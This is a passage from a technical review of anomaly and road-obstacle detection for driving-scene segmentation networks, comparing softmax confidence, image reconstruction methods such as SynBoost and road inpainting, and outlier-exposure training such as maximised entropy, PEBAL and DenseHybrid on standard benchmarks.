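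This solves only part of the problem. On 60 web photographs from the 2019 collection that later supplied part of RoadAnomaly21, the full method raised the AP from 20.6% to 25.8%, and the FPR95 was still 49.7%. In the video datasets that Rai and colleagues tested, plain MaxLogit beat maximum softmax by at most three points. Jung and colleagues warn that smoothing may erase very small obstacles. Standardisation also cannot help with a crate whose highest logit is typical of road, because the crate's score is then close to zero, like a road pixel's.

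### Cracks, gravel and reflections

A road can also get a high anomaly score simply because it looks unusual. Chan and colleagues suggest that cracks and leaves may trigger false alarms, and that a gravel or wet surface may differ enough from the training images to look like an anomaly itself. Their AP results for each surface in RoadObstacle21 bear this out only in part:

| Surface | Images | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis distance | Dropout | Ensemble |
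|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark asphalt with wet leaves | 47 | 69.3% | 46.7% | 21.7% | 5.6% |
| Grey asphalt | 66 | 43.4% | 84.7% | 11.4% | 17.3% |
| Gravel | 33 | 39.5% | 65.8% | 27.9% | 33.4% |
| Bricks | 39 | 32.7% | 83.6% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| Cracked road beside snow | 40 | 11.7% | 25.9% | 6.5% | 34.3% |
| Motorway | 30 | 4.8% | 61.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Sun reflected off a wet road | 72 | 2.1% | 13.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
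| All surfaces together | 327 | 15.7% | 20.9% | 3.7% | 1.1% |

Maximum softmax coped well with leaves and gravel, but cracks and reflections do seem to be a problem.

As with the types of object, the share of anomalous pixels may differ between groups, so comparisons within a row are safer than those between rows. On the motorway, maximum softmax reached 4.8% and the Mahalanobis distance reached 61.2%, although both used the same network. The network's features therefore distinguished the obstacles from the motorway, but the softmax score did not reflect this.

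Reflections are hard for every method. Even maximized entropy, which was trained on stand-in outliers and did best on the dataset overall, had an AP of only 43.2% on the reflection images. On extra images not counted in the main scores, maximum softmax had an AP of 6.0% at night and 1.6% in a snowstorm.

The ensemble's results look less poor here than in the pooled score. Its AP was above 33% on both gravel and cracked road, far above maximum softmax. Disagreement between the members evidently helped locate obstacles on those surfaces, but the level that marked an obstacle probably differed between roads, so ranking all the roads together hid the signal. Even so, the ensemble's average component F1 was 0.0% on both surfaces, so it produced no usable outlines.

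Blum and colleagues noticed that false alarms in unfamiliar-looking scenes coincided with wrong labels from the segmentation network. If the network mislabels a strange patch of pavement, low confidence there is appropriate, even though the patch contains no unknown object.

### What confidence does measure

A separate test by Blum and colleagues showed that softmax confidence is much better at finding ordinary labelling errors. They used foggy street images, difficult driving scenes from around the world from the WildDash collection, and 50 images from Mapillary Vistas, another varied street collection.

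Softmax entropy had an AP of 68.4%, compared with 67.4% for maximum softmax and 38.9% for guessing. No other score from the same standard network beat softmax entropy. Nearest-neighbour density came closest with 68.0%, although it had been nearly three times as good as entropy at finding the pasted objects in Fishyscapes Static. The Dirichlet network, which had the highest AP on Lost and Found, scored only 65.0% here.

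In this test, softmax entropy scored about halfway between guessing and perfect. On the unknown objects in Lost and Found, it scored less than 3% of the way from guessing to perfect.

Training explains much of this contrast. For each labelled pixel, the usual training penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The penalty is 4.6 if the network gives that class 1%, but only 0.9 if it spreads its probability across classes and gives the correct one 40%. Over many images, the network learns to lower its confidence in situations where it tends to be wrong. A crate has no correct class among the 19, and training skips void pixels, so there is no penalty for labelling a crate "road" with 97% probability.

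A network's confidence can be reasonable on average even if the network is badly wrong about unknown objects such as crates. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) includes a calibration check, which compares a network's confidence with how often it is right. The gap was limited, and the paper describes the network as "not arbitrarily overconfident". Unknown objects would barely affect such a check even if the test images contained them. In RoadObstacle21, obstacles make up about 0.3% of the scored pixels. If a network gave every one of those pixels a wrong label with 97% confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy would grow by about 0.3 percentage points.

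## Why did comparing the image with a reconstruction help?

If a network labels a crate "road" with 99% probability, its confidence score can't flag the error. Reconstruction methods can still catch it because they generate an image of the scene from the predicted labels and compare it with the photograph. The generated image should show road where the photograph shows a crate.

These methods beat the confidence baselines on most datasets. However, ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, suggest that the gain came more from the network trained to compare the two images, and from its training examples, than from the reconstruction.

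### From the label map back to an image

Earlier reconstruction methods used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then decompress it. The hope was that unfamiliar objects would decompress badly. Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, found that autoencoders tend to produce a lower-quality copy of the whole picture, whatever it contains. They therefore reconstructed the image from the label map, which has no way to record a crate. Their method has three steps:

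1. A segmentation network assigns a known class to every pixel.
2. A generator, which has learned from Cityscapes to turn label maps into realistic street images, produces a new image from these labels.
3. A discrepancy network compares the new image with the photograph, using the label map as a third input, and gives each pixel an anomaly score.

If the crate's pixels have the label "road", the generator draws plain road in their place.

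The label map preserves the layout of the scene but not its appearance, so a red car may be grey in the reconstruction, and every building may have a different front. Subtracting one image from the other would therefore not isolate the crate, and the discrepancy network has to learn which differences matter. It extracts features from both images with VGG, an older image classification network, and measures at several scales how well they match at each position. It then combines these measurements with the image and label features to produce the final map.

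A simpler comparison was enough for adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an image that make the segmentation fail. These attacks corrupt the entire label map, so the regenerated street looks nothing like the original, whereas a crate changes only a small part of the picture. Lis and colleagues detected the attacks from the distance between the edge patterns of the two images, with a ROC area of at least 90% in every test.

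Lis and colleagues trained the discrepancy network without showing it any unknown objects. They took correct Cityscapes label maps, gave randomly chosen objects a wrong class, and generated images from the altered maps. The network then learned to find the altered objects. Because only foreground objects had wrong labels in training, it might have learned to flag every foreground object. But in their examples, it flagged people whom one segmentation network had mislabelled and did not flag people whom another had labelled correctly.

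The method can still miss an unknown object that resembles its assigned class. Lis and colleagues give the examples of animals labelled "person" and a load of hay labelled "vegetation", and note that the car would at least detect that something is there. The method also raised false alarms over an unusual fence and a dark sky.

### Erasing the road and filling it in

A generator trained on Cityscapes draws roads like those in Cityscapes. If the real road is gravel or cracked asphalt, the whole surface in the reconstruction may differ from the photograph. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2020) avoided this by erasing pieces of the road and filling them in from their surroundings, a technique called inpainting.

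The method first outlines the drivable area, which consists of everything a segmentation network labels road or sidewalk, plus any region entirely enclosed by them. It then takes a window of 400 by 400 pixels, erases the road in the central 200 by 200, and uses a ready-made inpainting network to fill the gap. If the gap covered a whole crate, the network usually fills it with plain road of the right texture, and can even preserve shadows.

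If the gap covers only part of the crate, the inpainting network may recreate the missing part. The windows therefore overlap by 70%, moving only 60 pixels at a time, so the method fills in most pixels about eleven times and averages the results. Before normalisation, the weight of each result is

$$w = 1 - \frac{2}{s}\max\left(|u-u_j|,\,|v-v_j|\right)$$

where $(u,v)$ is the pixel, $(u_j,v_j)$ is the centre of the erased patch and $s$ is its width. A pixel at the centre has a weight of 1, and a pixel at the edge, where part of an obstacle is more likely to reappear, has a weight of 0.

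A discrepancy network then compares the photograph with the filled-in version, since the filled-in version never reproduces road markings and texture exactly. To train the network, Lis and colleagues pasted people, vehicles, traffic lights and signs from Cityscapes onto the road. The sharp edges of the pasted objects made the network too sensitive to fine detail, which caused false alarms on rough roads, so the researchers blurred the training images and added noise.

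The road outline was a weak point. On the hidden Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, scored on the road only, the method had an FPR95 of 1.0% with the correct outline and 99.1% with the predicted one. In one photograph, the segmentation network classed an obstacle near a vehicle's shadow as background, so the method never examined it. Lis and colleagues argue that this is safe because the car won't drive outside the predicted road, but that is true only if the planner uses the same outline.

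### Adding the network's uncertainty

Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, noticed that softmax entropy and resynthesis tend to fail on different objects. They distinguish three ways in which a network can mislabel an unknown object:

| What the network does | Softmax entropy | Resynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Labels a whole bird "person" | Low, misses it | Can detect it |
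| Splits a dog into "person", "vegetation" and "terrain" | High, detects it | Unreliable, because the generator can't draw such a mixture |
| Labels boxes as part of the street | Low, misses them | Can detect them |

Their method, SynBoost, uses both signals. Besides the photograph, the generated image and the label map, its comparison network receives three extra maps. One is softmax entropy. Another is the softmax distance, which is high when the top two classes have similar probabilities:

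$$D = 1 - p_{\text{first}} + p_{\text{second}}$$

With probabilities of 50% and 45%, $D$ is 0.95, and with 97% and 1% it is 0.04. The third map is the perceptual difference, the gap between the VGG features of the photograph $x$ and those of the generated image $r$, added up over the layers of VGG:

$$V(x,r) = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{M_i}\left\|F^{(i)}(x)-F^{(i)}(r)\right\|_1$$

Here $F^{(i)}$ is the output of layer $i$, which has $M_i$ elements. Comparing features makes the result depend more on the picture's content than on its exact colours.

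SynBoost multiplies its image features by features computed from these maps, which directs the comparison towards uncertain areas. It then averages the network's output with the three maps, using weights that Di Biase and colleagues found by trying different combinations. They also added void objects from Cityscapes to the training examples as stand-in outliers. Ohgushi and colleagues similarly combined entropy with the perceptual difference between real and reconstructed highway images, according to the survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022).

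### Results on the benchmarks

Chan and colleagues tested all three methods, but ran road inpainting only where scoring is limited to the road. Each cell gives AP and FPR95 in percent.

| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, public part | Lost and Found, test part without children and bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 28.0 / 72.0 | 15.7 / 16.6 | 5.6 / 40.5 | 30.1 / 33.2 |
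| Image resynthesis | 52.3 / 25.9 | 37.2 / 4.7 | 5.1 / 29.8 | 57.1 / 8.8 |
| Road inpainting | – | 52.6 / 47.1 | – | 83.0 / 35.7 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 / 61.9 | 70.3 / 3.1 | 64.9 / 30.9 | 81.8 / 4.6 |

Resynthesis roughly doubled the AP of maximum softmax on three of the four datasets. On RoadObstacle21, AP rose even though resynthesis found fewer of the 388 obstacles than softmax at an overlap threshold of 0.5 (54 against 62). At the same threshold, it marked only about half as many false regions (773 against 1,503). Road inpainting found 257 obstacles with 586 false regions, and SynBoost found 203 with 363.

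On the public Fishyscapes images, resynthesis had a slightly lower AP than softmax. This seems to be mostly due to false alarms beside the road. When Lis and colleagues scored only the road in the same 100 images, resynthesis reached an AP of 64.4%. Excluding the rest of the scene also raises the AP expected from random guessing, but probably to no more than 1% or 2%. Some of the false alarms may even be reasonable. The original Lost and Found test, for example, counted a flagged rubbish container as an error because it had no obstacle label.

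Resynthesis looked much better by ROC area than by AP or FPR95. Di Biase and colleagues rebuilt the method with stronger segmentation and generator networks and got a ROC area of 0.93 on Lost and Found. On the hidden Fishyscapes images, which come from the same recordings, their version had an AP of 5.7% and an FPR95 of 48.1%. SynBoost, which used the same two networks, had an AP of 43.2% and an FPR95 of 15.8%. Neither method retrains the segmentation network, so accuracy on the known classes doesn't change.

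Road inpainting has a good AP but a poor FPR95, which is consistent with some obstacles lying outside the predicted road outline. It is less clear why SynBoost has a much worse FPR95 than resynthesis on RoadAnomaly21 (61.9% against 25.9%). Its softmax maps may contribute, since maximum softmax alone does even worse on those images, but Chan and colleagues did not test this.

### How much comes from the reconstruction?

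The road inpainting paper provides the most direct evidence. Lis and colleagues retrained the discrepancy network with parts of the method changed or removed. In one version, they gave the network two copies of the photograph instead of the photograph and a reconstruction. The table shows AP and FPR95 in percent. The daylight and snowfall images are their own.

| Version | Daylight | Snowfall | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, public part, road only |
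|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.7 / 2.3 | 55.3 / 10.8 | 87.0 / 3.1 |
| Two copies of the photograph | 81.9 / 2.8 | 31.7 / 13.7 | 84.8 / 2.9 |
| Resynthesis instead of inpainting | 69.9 / 8.4 | 53.9 / 13.1 | 75.6 / 5.4 |
| Inpainting with a plain pixel difference | 15.3 / 40.2 | 28.8 / 36.2 | 21.1 / 48.4 |

Removing the reconstruction lowered the AP in daylight by only 2.8 points, while removing the discrepancy network lowered it by 69 points, to below the 26.2% that softmax entropy scored on the same images. The trained network could therefore recognise most obstacles in daylight from the photograph alone, presumably because it had learned what ordinary road and pasted objects look like.

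Even the 2.8 points are uncertain. Lis and colleagues report a single result for each version. When Di Biase and colleagues trained their similar network from five random starting points, its AP had a standard deviation of 5 to 9 points. The full method was also slightly ahead on Fishyscapes, but that result comes from the same two trained networks.

Replacing inpainting with resynthesis gave a worse daylight result than using no reconstruction. A generator that draws the wrong kind of road seems to add misleading differences between the image and its reconstruction.

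Reconstruction helped far more in the snow, where it raised the AP from 31.7% to 55.3%. The inpainting network can copy a snowy surface from the surrounding pixels, even though the discrepancy network was never trained on one. One would expect reconstruction to be most useful in this situation, but the evidence is 55 frames from a single scene. Scores on these frames also changed a lot for other reasons. For example, leaving out the training noise raised the full method's AP to 65.7%.

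The choice of training examples also had a large effect. The original resynthesis method, trained on swapped labels, scored 34.5% on the daylight images. The version with resynthesis in the table, whose discrepancy network learned from objects pasted onto the road, scored 69.9%. The training examples are the main difference between the two, but they also differ in some other details, such as the label input.

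Di Biase and colleagues' ablation of SynBoost supports this. They measured AP and FPR95 on the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images and averaged the results over the five training runs. Each row appears to show SynBoost with one more part removed than in the row above.

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55% | 40% |
| Without the final averaging | 58% | 66% |
| Also without the uncertainty maps | 39% | 64% |
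| Also without void objects in training | 15% | 63% |
| Rebuilt image resynthesis | 6% | 48% |

Adding the void objects raised the AP by 24 points, and adding the uncertainty maps raised it by another 19. Softmax entropy is a poor detector on its own, but it evidently gives the comparison network information that the generated image does not. The final averaging lowers the AP slightly but greatly improves the FPR95. Di Biase and colleagues think the averaging helps because the comparison network is itself overconfident. When they let the network learn the averaging weights during training, the FPR95 rose from 39.6% to 58.6%.

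The SynBoost paper includes no test of the method without the generated image, so its results can't show how much the reconstruction adds. Lis and colleagues had run a similar test in 2019 on two versions of their discrepancy network, one using the labels without the generated image and the other using the generated image without the labels. Both were less accurate than the full method but still competitive.

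An untrained comparison can work better with features than with colours. In *Synthesize then Compare*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2020) passed both the photograph and the generated image through the segmentation network and measured the angle between the two images' features at each pixel. To reduce the false alarms that flaws in the generated images still caused, they replaced the score with one minus the highest softmax probability wherever that probability exceeded a threshold. This brings back the original problem, because a crate that the network labels "road" with a probability above the threshold gets a low score, however different the two images look.

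The inpainting team later dropped reconstruction. In *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection*, Lis, Honari and colleagues (2022) trained a single network on road scenes with pasted objects, choosing smaller objects for more distant positions. The network also receives a map of how many pixels a metre-wide object would cover at each point on the road, which helps it to ignore nearby leaves without missing a distant obstacle. On RoadObstacle21, it reached an AP of 75.2% and an average component F1 of 67.1%, compared with 54.1% and 36.0% for inpainting in the same table. The new method also has a more modern feature extractor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping reconstruction, but it does show that a strong obstacle detector can work without it.

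### Running time

SynBoost took 1,514 milliseconds per image on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres in that time. The segmentation network took 1,256 of those milliseconds, image generation took 192, and the comparison took 66.

Di Biase and colleagues also built a version with faster segmentation and generator networks, which took 175 milliseconds, enough time for the car to travel about 2.4 metres. Compared with the full version, AP on the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images fell from 55.1% to 36.0%, and the segmentation network's mIoU on the known classes fell from 83.5% to 70.6%.

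To save time and memory, SynBoost compares the images at a quarter of their original width and height, so an obstacle 20 pixels wide shrinks to five. Di Biase and colleagues report that its common failures include small objects, objects that blend into the background, and scenes that don't look like city streets. Some recent methods avoid running several networks in sequence. *LARAD* (2026), for example, adds a small attention branch to one segmentation network.

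### Reconstruction with diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, can produce more realistic reconstructions than older generators. The models have to remove the unknown object while leaving everything else unchanged, which *Single-Step Reconstruction-Free Anomaly Detection and Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2025) calls a key challenge for this approach.

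Jiang, Ancha and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalies-by-Synthesis*, tried it for robots that drive off-road. Their diffusion model learned from images of natural terrain, and they treated vehicles, buildings and people as anomalies. Given a photograph $x$, the method looks for an edited image $x'$ with a high value of

$$q(x')\,\exp\left(-\lambda\|x'-x\|^2\right)$$

The first factor is high if the edited image resembles the training images, and the second is high if it stays close to the photograph. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In practice, the model turned a vehicle into dirt and blended buildings into the sky.

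Editing also slightly changed the rest of the image, so comparing colours again worked badly. On two off-road datasets, RUGD and RELLIS, it gave an AP of 30.2% and 14.4%. Jiang and colleagues instead compared features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and averaged the differences over segments of the image. This raised AP to 70.9% and 56.8%. But searching for the nearest training features, with CLIP and the same kind of segments but no reconstruction, reached 70.5% and 53.6%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the features. Editing an image took about 18 seconds, or 1.8 seconds with a faster sampling method that was slightly less accurate.

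Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*, applied diffusion to the road benchmarks without generating an image. They trained a small diffusion model on features from a segmentation network. To score a feature, their method adds random noise $\epsilon$ to it and has the model estimate that noise. The anomaly score depends on the angle between the true noise and the estimate $\hat\epsilon$:

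$$s = -\frac{\hat\epsilon\cdot\epsilon}{\|\hat\epsilon\|\,\|\epsilon\|}$$

For a familiar feature, the feature and its estimate point in similar directions and the score is low. The estimate should be worse for an unfamiliar feature, because the model has only learned to recover familiar ones.

Galesso and colleagues also fully reconstructed the features and measured how far the result was from the original. On the 60 web photographs from 2019, reconstruction reached an AP of 84.6% at its best noise level, compared with 86.7% for the angle. At the lowest noise level, reconstruction reached only 52.5%, while the angle still reached 86.7%.

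By design, the model treated each feature separately. A version that could also use neighbouring features had an AP of 67.3% on the web photographs, compared with 84.7% for the model that treated them separately, because it could infer an unknown object's features from those around them. Road inpainting has a similar problem when it erases only part of a crate.

The full method also averages in an uncertainty score from the segmentation network. On RoadAnomaly21, it had an AP of 90.8% and an FPR95 of 8.4%. This was far better than resynthesis or SynBoost and required no stand-in outliers, though the segmentation network was also newer. On RoadObstacle21, it had an AP of 64.3%, below SynBoost's 70.3%, and an FPR95 of 2.6%. Galesso and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the coarse resolution of the features, since each one covers a whole square of the image and the obstacles are often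 small.

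## Why did training on stand-in outliers help?

Ordinary training never penalises a network for confidently labelling a crate "road". Outlier exposure adds this penalty by also training the network on objects outside its 19 classes, such as cats and laptops, and raising the loss when it labels them confidently. This is meant to lower the network's confidence on crates and mattresses too, even though they were not in its training data.

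Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues proposed outlier exposure for whole-image classifiers in a 2019 paper. Bevandić and colleagues used a similar approach for street scenes in *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift* (2019), taking the outliers from ImageNet. In the first SegmentMeIfYouCan results, a network trained with outlier exposure had the highest AP on both new datasets, although its anomaly score was ordinary softmax entropy.

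### A penalty for confident labels

That network came from Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), who described it in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*. They took a version of DeepLab-v3+ already trained on Cityscapes and trained it further with a two-part loss:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{Cityscapes}}\left[-\log p_y\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{COCO}}\left[-\frac{1}{19}\sum_{c=1}^{19}\log p_c\right]$$

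The first part is the usual penalty for street scenes, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The second part applies to pictures from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. These have no correct class, so the loss averages the penalty over all 19 classes, as if each were correct in turn. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk set the balancing constant $\lambda$ to 0.9, which gives the COCO part nine times the weight of the Cityscapes part.

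A toy network with three classes shows what the second part does to a pixel of a stand-in object:

| Probabilities of road, car and person | Penalty | Softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1% and 1% | 3.08 | 0.11 |
| 50%, 30% and 20% | 1.17 | 1.03 |
| One third each | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The penalty is lowest when every class has the same probability. Entropy is also highest at that point, so the method is called maximised entropy.

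For this pixel, the slope of the penalty with respect to each logit is that class's probability minus one third. In the first row, the slope is 0.65 for "road" and −0.32 for each of the others, so a training step lowers the "road" logit and raises the other two. On a real road pixel, the Cityscapes part of the loss raises the "road" logit. The network can keep both the penalty and the Cityscapes part low only if it computes different features for road and for the stand-in objects.

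Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk removed every COCO picture that contained a person, a car or any other Cityscapes object, to avoid teaching the network to be unsure about known classes. This left 46,751 pictures. In each epoch (one pass through the training data), they mixed 297 of these, chosen at random, with the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. Training took four epochs, so the network saw at most 1,188 stand-in pictures.

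### The same score on a retrained network

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk measured softmax entropy on the Lost and Found test images before and after this training. AP rose from 46% to 76%, and FPR95 fell from 35% to 9%. The architecture and the entropy formula stayed the same, so the gain came from the training.

Entropy here is divided by its maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1. After training on stand-in outliers, the median entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.59 for obstacle pixels and fell from 0.02 to 0.01 for road pixels. The network therefore became less certain about obstacles and slightly more certain about the road.

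The training made ordinary segmentation slightly worse, lowering the network's mIoU on the known classes from 90.3% to about 89%. DualGCNNet, a weaker network, had a smaller gain in AP on Lost and Found, from 36% to 51%, and a larger drop in mIoU, from 80% to 76%.

Chan and colleagues later tested the retrained network in SegmentMeIfYouCan. Chan and Rottmann worked on both the method and the benchmark. The table also includes SynBoost, the best reconstruction method in that comparison, and the void classifier, which was trained on Cityscapes void pixels instead of COCO. Each cell gives AP and FPR95 in percent.

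| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, public part | Lost and Found, test part without children and bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 28.0 / 72.0 | 15.7 / 16.6 | 5.6 / 40.5 | 30.1 / 33.2 |
| Void classifier | 36.8 / 63.5 | 9.2 / 41.5 | 11.7 / 15.3 | 4.4 / 47.0 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 / 61.9 | 70.3 / 3.1 | 64.9 / 30.9 | 81.8 / 4.6 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5 / 15.0 | 85.1 / 0.8 | 44.3 / 37.7 | 77.9 / 9.7 |

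On RoadObstacle21, maximised entropy's FPR95 of 0.8% means that it wrongly flags fewer than three pixels for every one it flags correctly, compared with 57 for maximum softmax. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, it finds 211 of the 388 obstacles, more than three times as many as softmax, and produces 158 false regions, about a tenth as many. It still misses almost half of the obstacles by this measure. Road inpainting finds more of them but also produces more false regions.

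Maximised entropy did much worse on the public Fishyscapes images, where its FPR95 is only three points lower than softmax's. Its FPR95 is far lower on the Lost and Found test images, where only the road area counts. Many of its false alarms on Fishyscapes are therefore probably beside the road. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows examples where maximised entropy gives trees and bushes high anomaly scores.

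### Removing false regions

Maximising entropy makes the network more sensitive, which can produce more false alarms. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk therefore added a second step, meta-classification, in which a small model evaluates each flagged region as a whole.

The method flags every pixel whose entropy exceeds a threshold and groups connected flagged pixels into regions. It describes each region by 83 numbers, including the mean and variance of the entropy, the region's size and position, and the classes of the pixels around it. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability, then predicts whether the region touches a real object. If the prediction is no, the method discards the region.

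The table shows errors on the Lost and Found test images, using the threshold of 0.3 or more that gave the fewest errors for each version. Lower thresholds are excluded because they hurt the segmentation of known classes too much.

| Version | Threshold | False regions | Missed objects | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.6 | 158 | 1,084 | 1,242 |
| Retrained network | 0.6 | 327 | 613 | 940 |
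| Original network with meta-classifier | 0.3 | 412 | 302 | 714 |
| Retrained network with meta-classifier | 0.3 | 290 | 308 | 598 |

The meta-classifier allows a much lower threshold. At 0.3, the retrained network alone missed 191 objects but marked 8,068 false regions. The meta-classifier removed almost all of the false regions but also discarded some correct ones, which raised the number of missed objects to 308.

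By this count, the meta-classifier helped more than the outlier training. Adding it to the original network cut the errors from 1,242 to 714, and retraining the network on stand-in outliers as well removed only another 116.

The meta-classifier's results are probably too optimistic. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk trained it on labelled regions from the Lost and Found test images, leaving out only the region it was about to judge. Because many of these images are nearly identical, the training data would often have included the same object or false alarm. The count is also lenient, because a region is treated as correct if it overlaps an object by even one pixel.

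### Why void pixels made poor stand-ins

Cityscapes already contains objects outside its 19 classes, in the void pixels that ordinary training ignores. Training on these objects requires no second dataset, and they already appear in street scenes with the right lighting. Blum and colleagues trained on the void pixels in two ways. One method maximised the softmax entropy on them. The other, the void classifier, added void as a twentieth class and used that class's score as the anomaly score. The table gives AP and FPR95 in percent on the hidden Fishyscapes images, and mIoU on Cityscapes.

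| Training | Lost and Found | Static | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, scored by softmax entropy | 2.9 / 44.8 | 15.4 / 39.8 | 80.3 |
| Maximised entropy on void pixels | 1.7 / 30.6 | 27.5 / 23.6 | 79.0 |
| Void classifier | 10.3 / 22.1 | 45.0 / 19.4 | 70.4 |

Maximising entropy on void pixels lowered AP on Lost and Found but improved FPR95. The void classifier did better on both datasets, but its mIoU fell by almost ten points. On RoadObstacle21, its AP was 9.2%, compared with 15.7% for plain softmax, so training on the wrong stand-ins can be worse than no outlier training.

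Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk also tried void pixels as stand-in outliers before they turned to COCO. They used the same network, loss and entropy score for both, and chose the best settings they found for each source. Training on void pixels gave an AP of 17% on Lost and Found, compared with 46% for the original network and 76% with COCO.

The training did make void objects in new Cityscapes images easier to detect. On the Lost and Found images, it raised the entropy of the obstacles but also of many ordinary pixels. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk concluded that void pixels are not diverse enough and are too specific to Cityscapes. The labelling may also contribute, because void includes distant, hidden and unidentifiable areas as well as objects. The network may therefore have partly learned to be unsure about anything unclear.

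Void pixels can be useful, since void objects greatly improved SynBoost's comparison network. But a set of stand-ins evidently needs variety. Bevandić and colleagues had made the same argument in reply to a paper that reported below-average results for outlier training. That paper averaged its results over many sets of outliers, including the handwritten digits of MNIST, which have little in common with anything on a road.

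### PEBAL: an extra class and an energy score

Tian and colleagues thought whole COCO pictures were poor training material, because an unknown object on the road is a small part of an otherwise ordinary scene. They cut objects out of 297 COCO pictures and trained the network on Cityscapes street scenes with those objects pasted in.

Their method is called PEBAL (pixel-wise energy-biased abstention learning). Its anomaly score is the energy, which is computed from the logits of the 19 known classes:

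$$E = -\log\sum_{c=1}^{19} e^{z_c}$$

Energy is a smoothed version of MaxLogit. For a pixel with logits 5, 0 and 1, the MaxLogit score is −5 and the energy is −5.02. Training pushes the energy of known pixels below −12 and the energy of pasted pixels above −6.

PEBAL also adds a twentieth class for abstaining, meaning that the pixel fits none of the others. The network can lower its loss by moving probability to this class, but only a fraction of that probability counts. The penalty for a pixel of class $y$ is

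$$-\log\left(p_y + \frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{a}\right), \qquad a = E^2$$

(Tian and colleagues print logits in place of the probabilities, but logits can be negative, and a negative number has no real logarithm.) At an energy of −12, $a$ is 144, so less than 1% of the abstention probability counts. At −2, $a$ is 4, so a quarter of it counts. The penalty for abstaining is therefore small only where the energy already suggests an unknown object.

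Tian and colleagues retrained only the last block, which has 1.3 million of the network's 137 million parameters. The mIoU fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points.

They also separated the effect of the energy formula from the effect of the training, using the same architecture throughout. The table gives AP and FPR95 in percent.

| Score | Lost and Found, test part | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, public part |
|---|---|---|
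| Maximum softmax | 38.2 / 18.6 | 4.6 / 40.6 |
| Energy without outlier training | 66.4 / 15.7 | 16.1 / 41.8 |
| PEBAL | 78.3 / 0.8 | 58.8 / 4.8 |

On the Lost and Found test images, most of the improvement in AP came from the formula. Training on stand-in outliers then cut the FPR95 from 15.7% to 0.8%. On the Fishyscapes images, where buildings and trees count too, most of the improvement in both measures came from the training.

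PEBAL did worse on the 60 web photographs from 2019, with an AP of 45.1% and an FPR95 of 44.6% on the same network. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the more diverse and realistic objects in these photographs.

### DenseHybrid: covering what the stand-ins leave out

The simplest way to use stand-ins is to train an extra output, or outlier head, to distinguish them from street pixels. *DenseHybrid* (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2022) illustrates the problem with this method using points on a plane. The head learns a border between the known points and the stand-ins. If real anomalies appear on a side that had no stand-ins, the head has learned no border there and classes them as known.

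Their alternative is to estimate how likely each pixel is under the training data. They use the sum $\sum_c e^{z_c}$ as an unnormalised likelihood, so its negative logarithm is the same energy as in PEBAL. This has a weakness of its own, because such models sometimes give unfamiliar data a high likelihood. DenseHybrid combines the two:

$$s = \log P_{\text{out}} - \log\sum_c e^{z_c}$$

Here $P_{\text{out}}$ is the outlier head's probability that the pixel is an outlier. Suppose the head gives a crate pixel 10% and a road pixel 5%, which hardly separates them. If the logarithm of the sum is 5 for the crate and 12 for the road, the scores are −7.3 and −15.0, so the crate stands out clearly.

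Grcić and colleagues took stand-in outliers from ADE20K, another collection of labelled photographs, and pasted them into street scenes. On the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, the outlier head alone had an AP of 42.9% and an FPR95 of 42.1%. The likelihood alone had an AP of 60.5% and an FPR95 of 7.4%, and combining the two gave 63.8% and 6.1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the likelihood, though training had also used the stand-ins to lower the likelihood of unfamiliar pixels.

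DenseHybrid's AP was lower than maximised entropy's on RoadAnomaly21, at 78.0%, and slightly higher on RoadObstacle21, at 87.1%. Its FPR95 was better on both, at 9.8% and 0.2%. The network for these tests was trained on two street datasets besides Cityscapes, so some of the improvement may come from the wider range of roads in its training data.

On the hidden Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, DenseHybrid (43.9%) and PEBAL (44.2%) had almost the same AP as SynBoost (43.2%), but they lowered the FPR95 from SynBoost's 15.8% to 6.2% for DenseHybrid and 7.6% for PEBAL. They are also faster than SynBoost because they don't generate an image. DenseHybrid added only 2.8 milliseconds to a segmentation time of 60.9 milliseconds.

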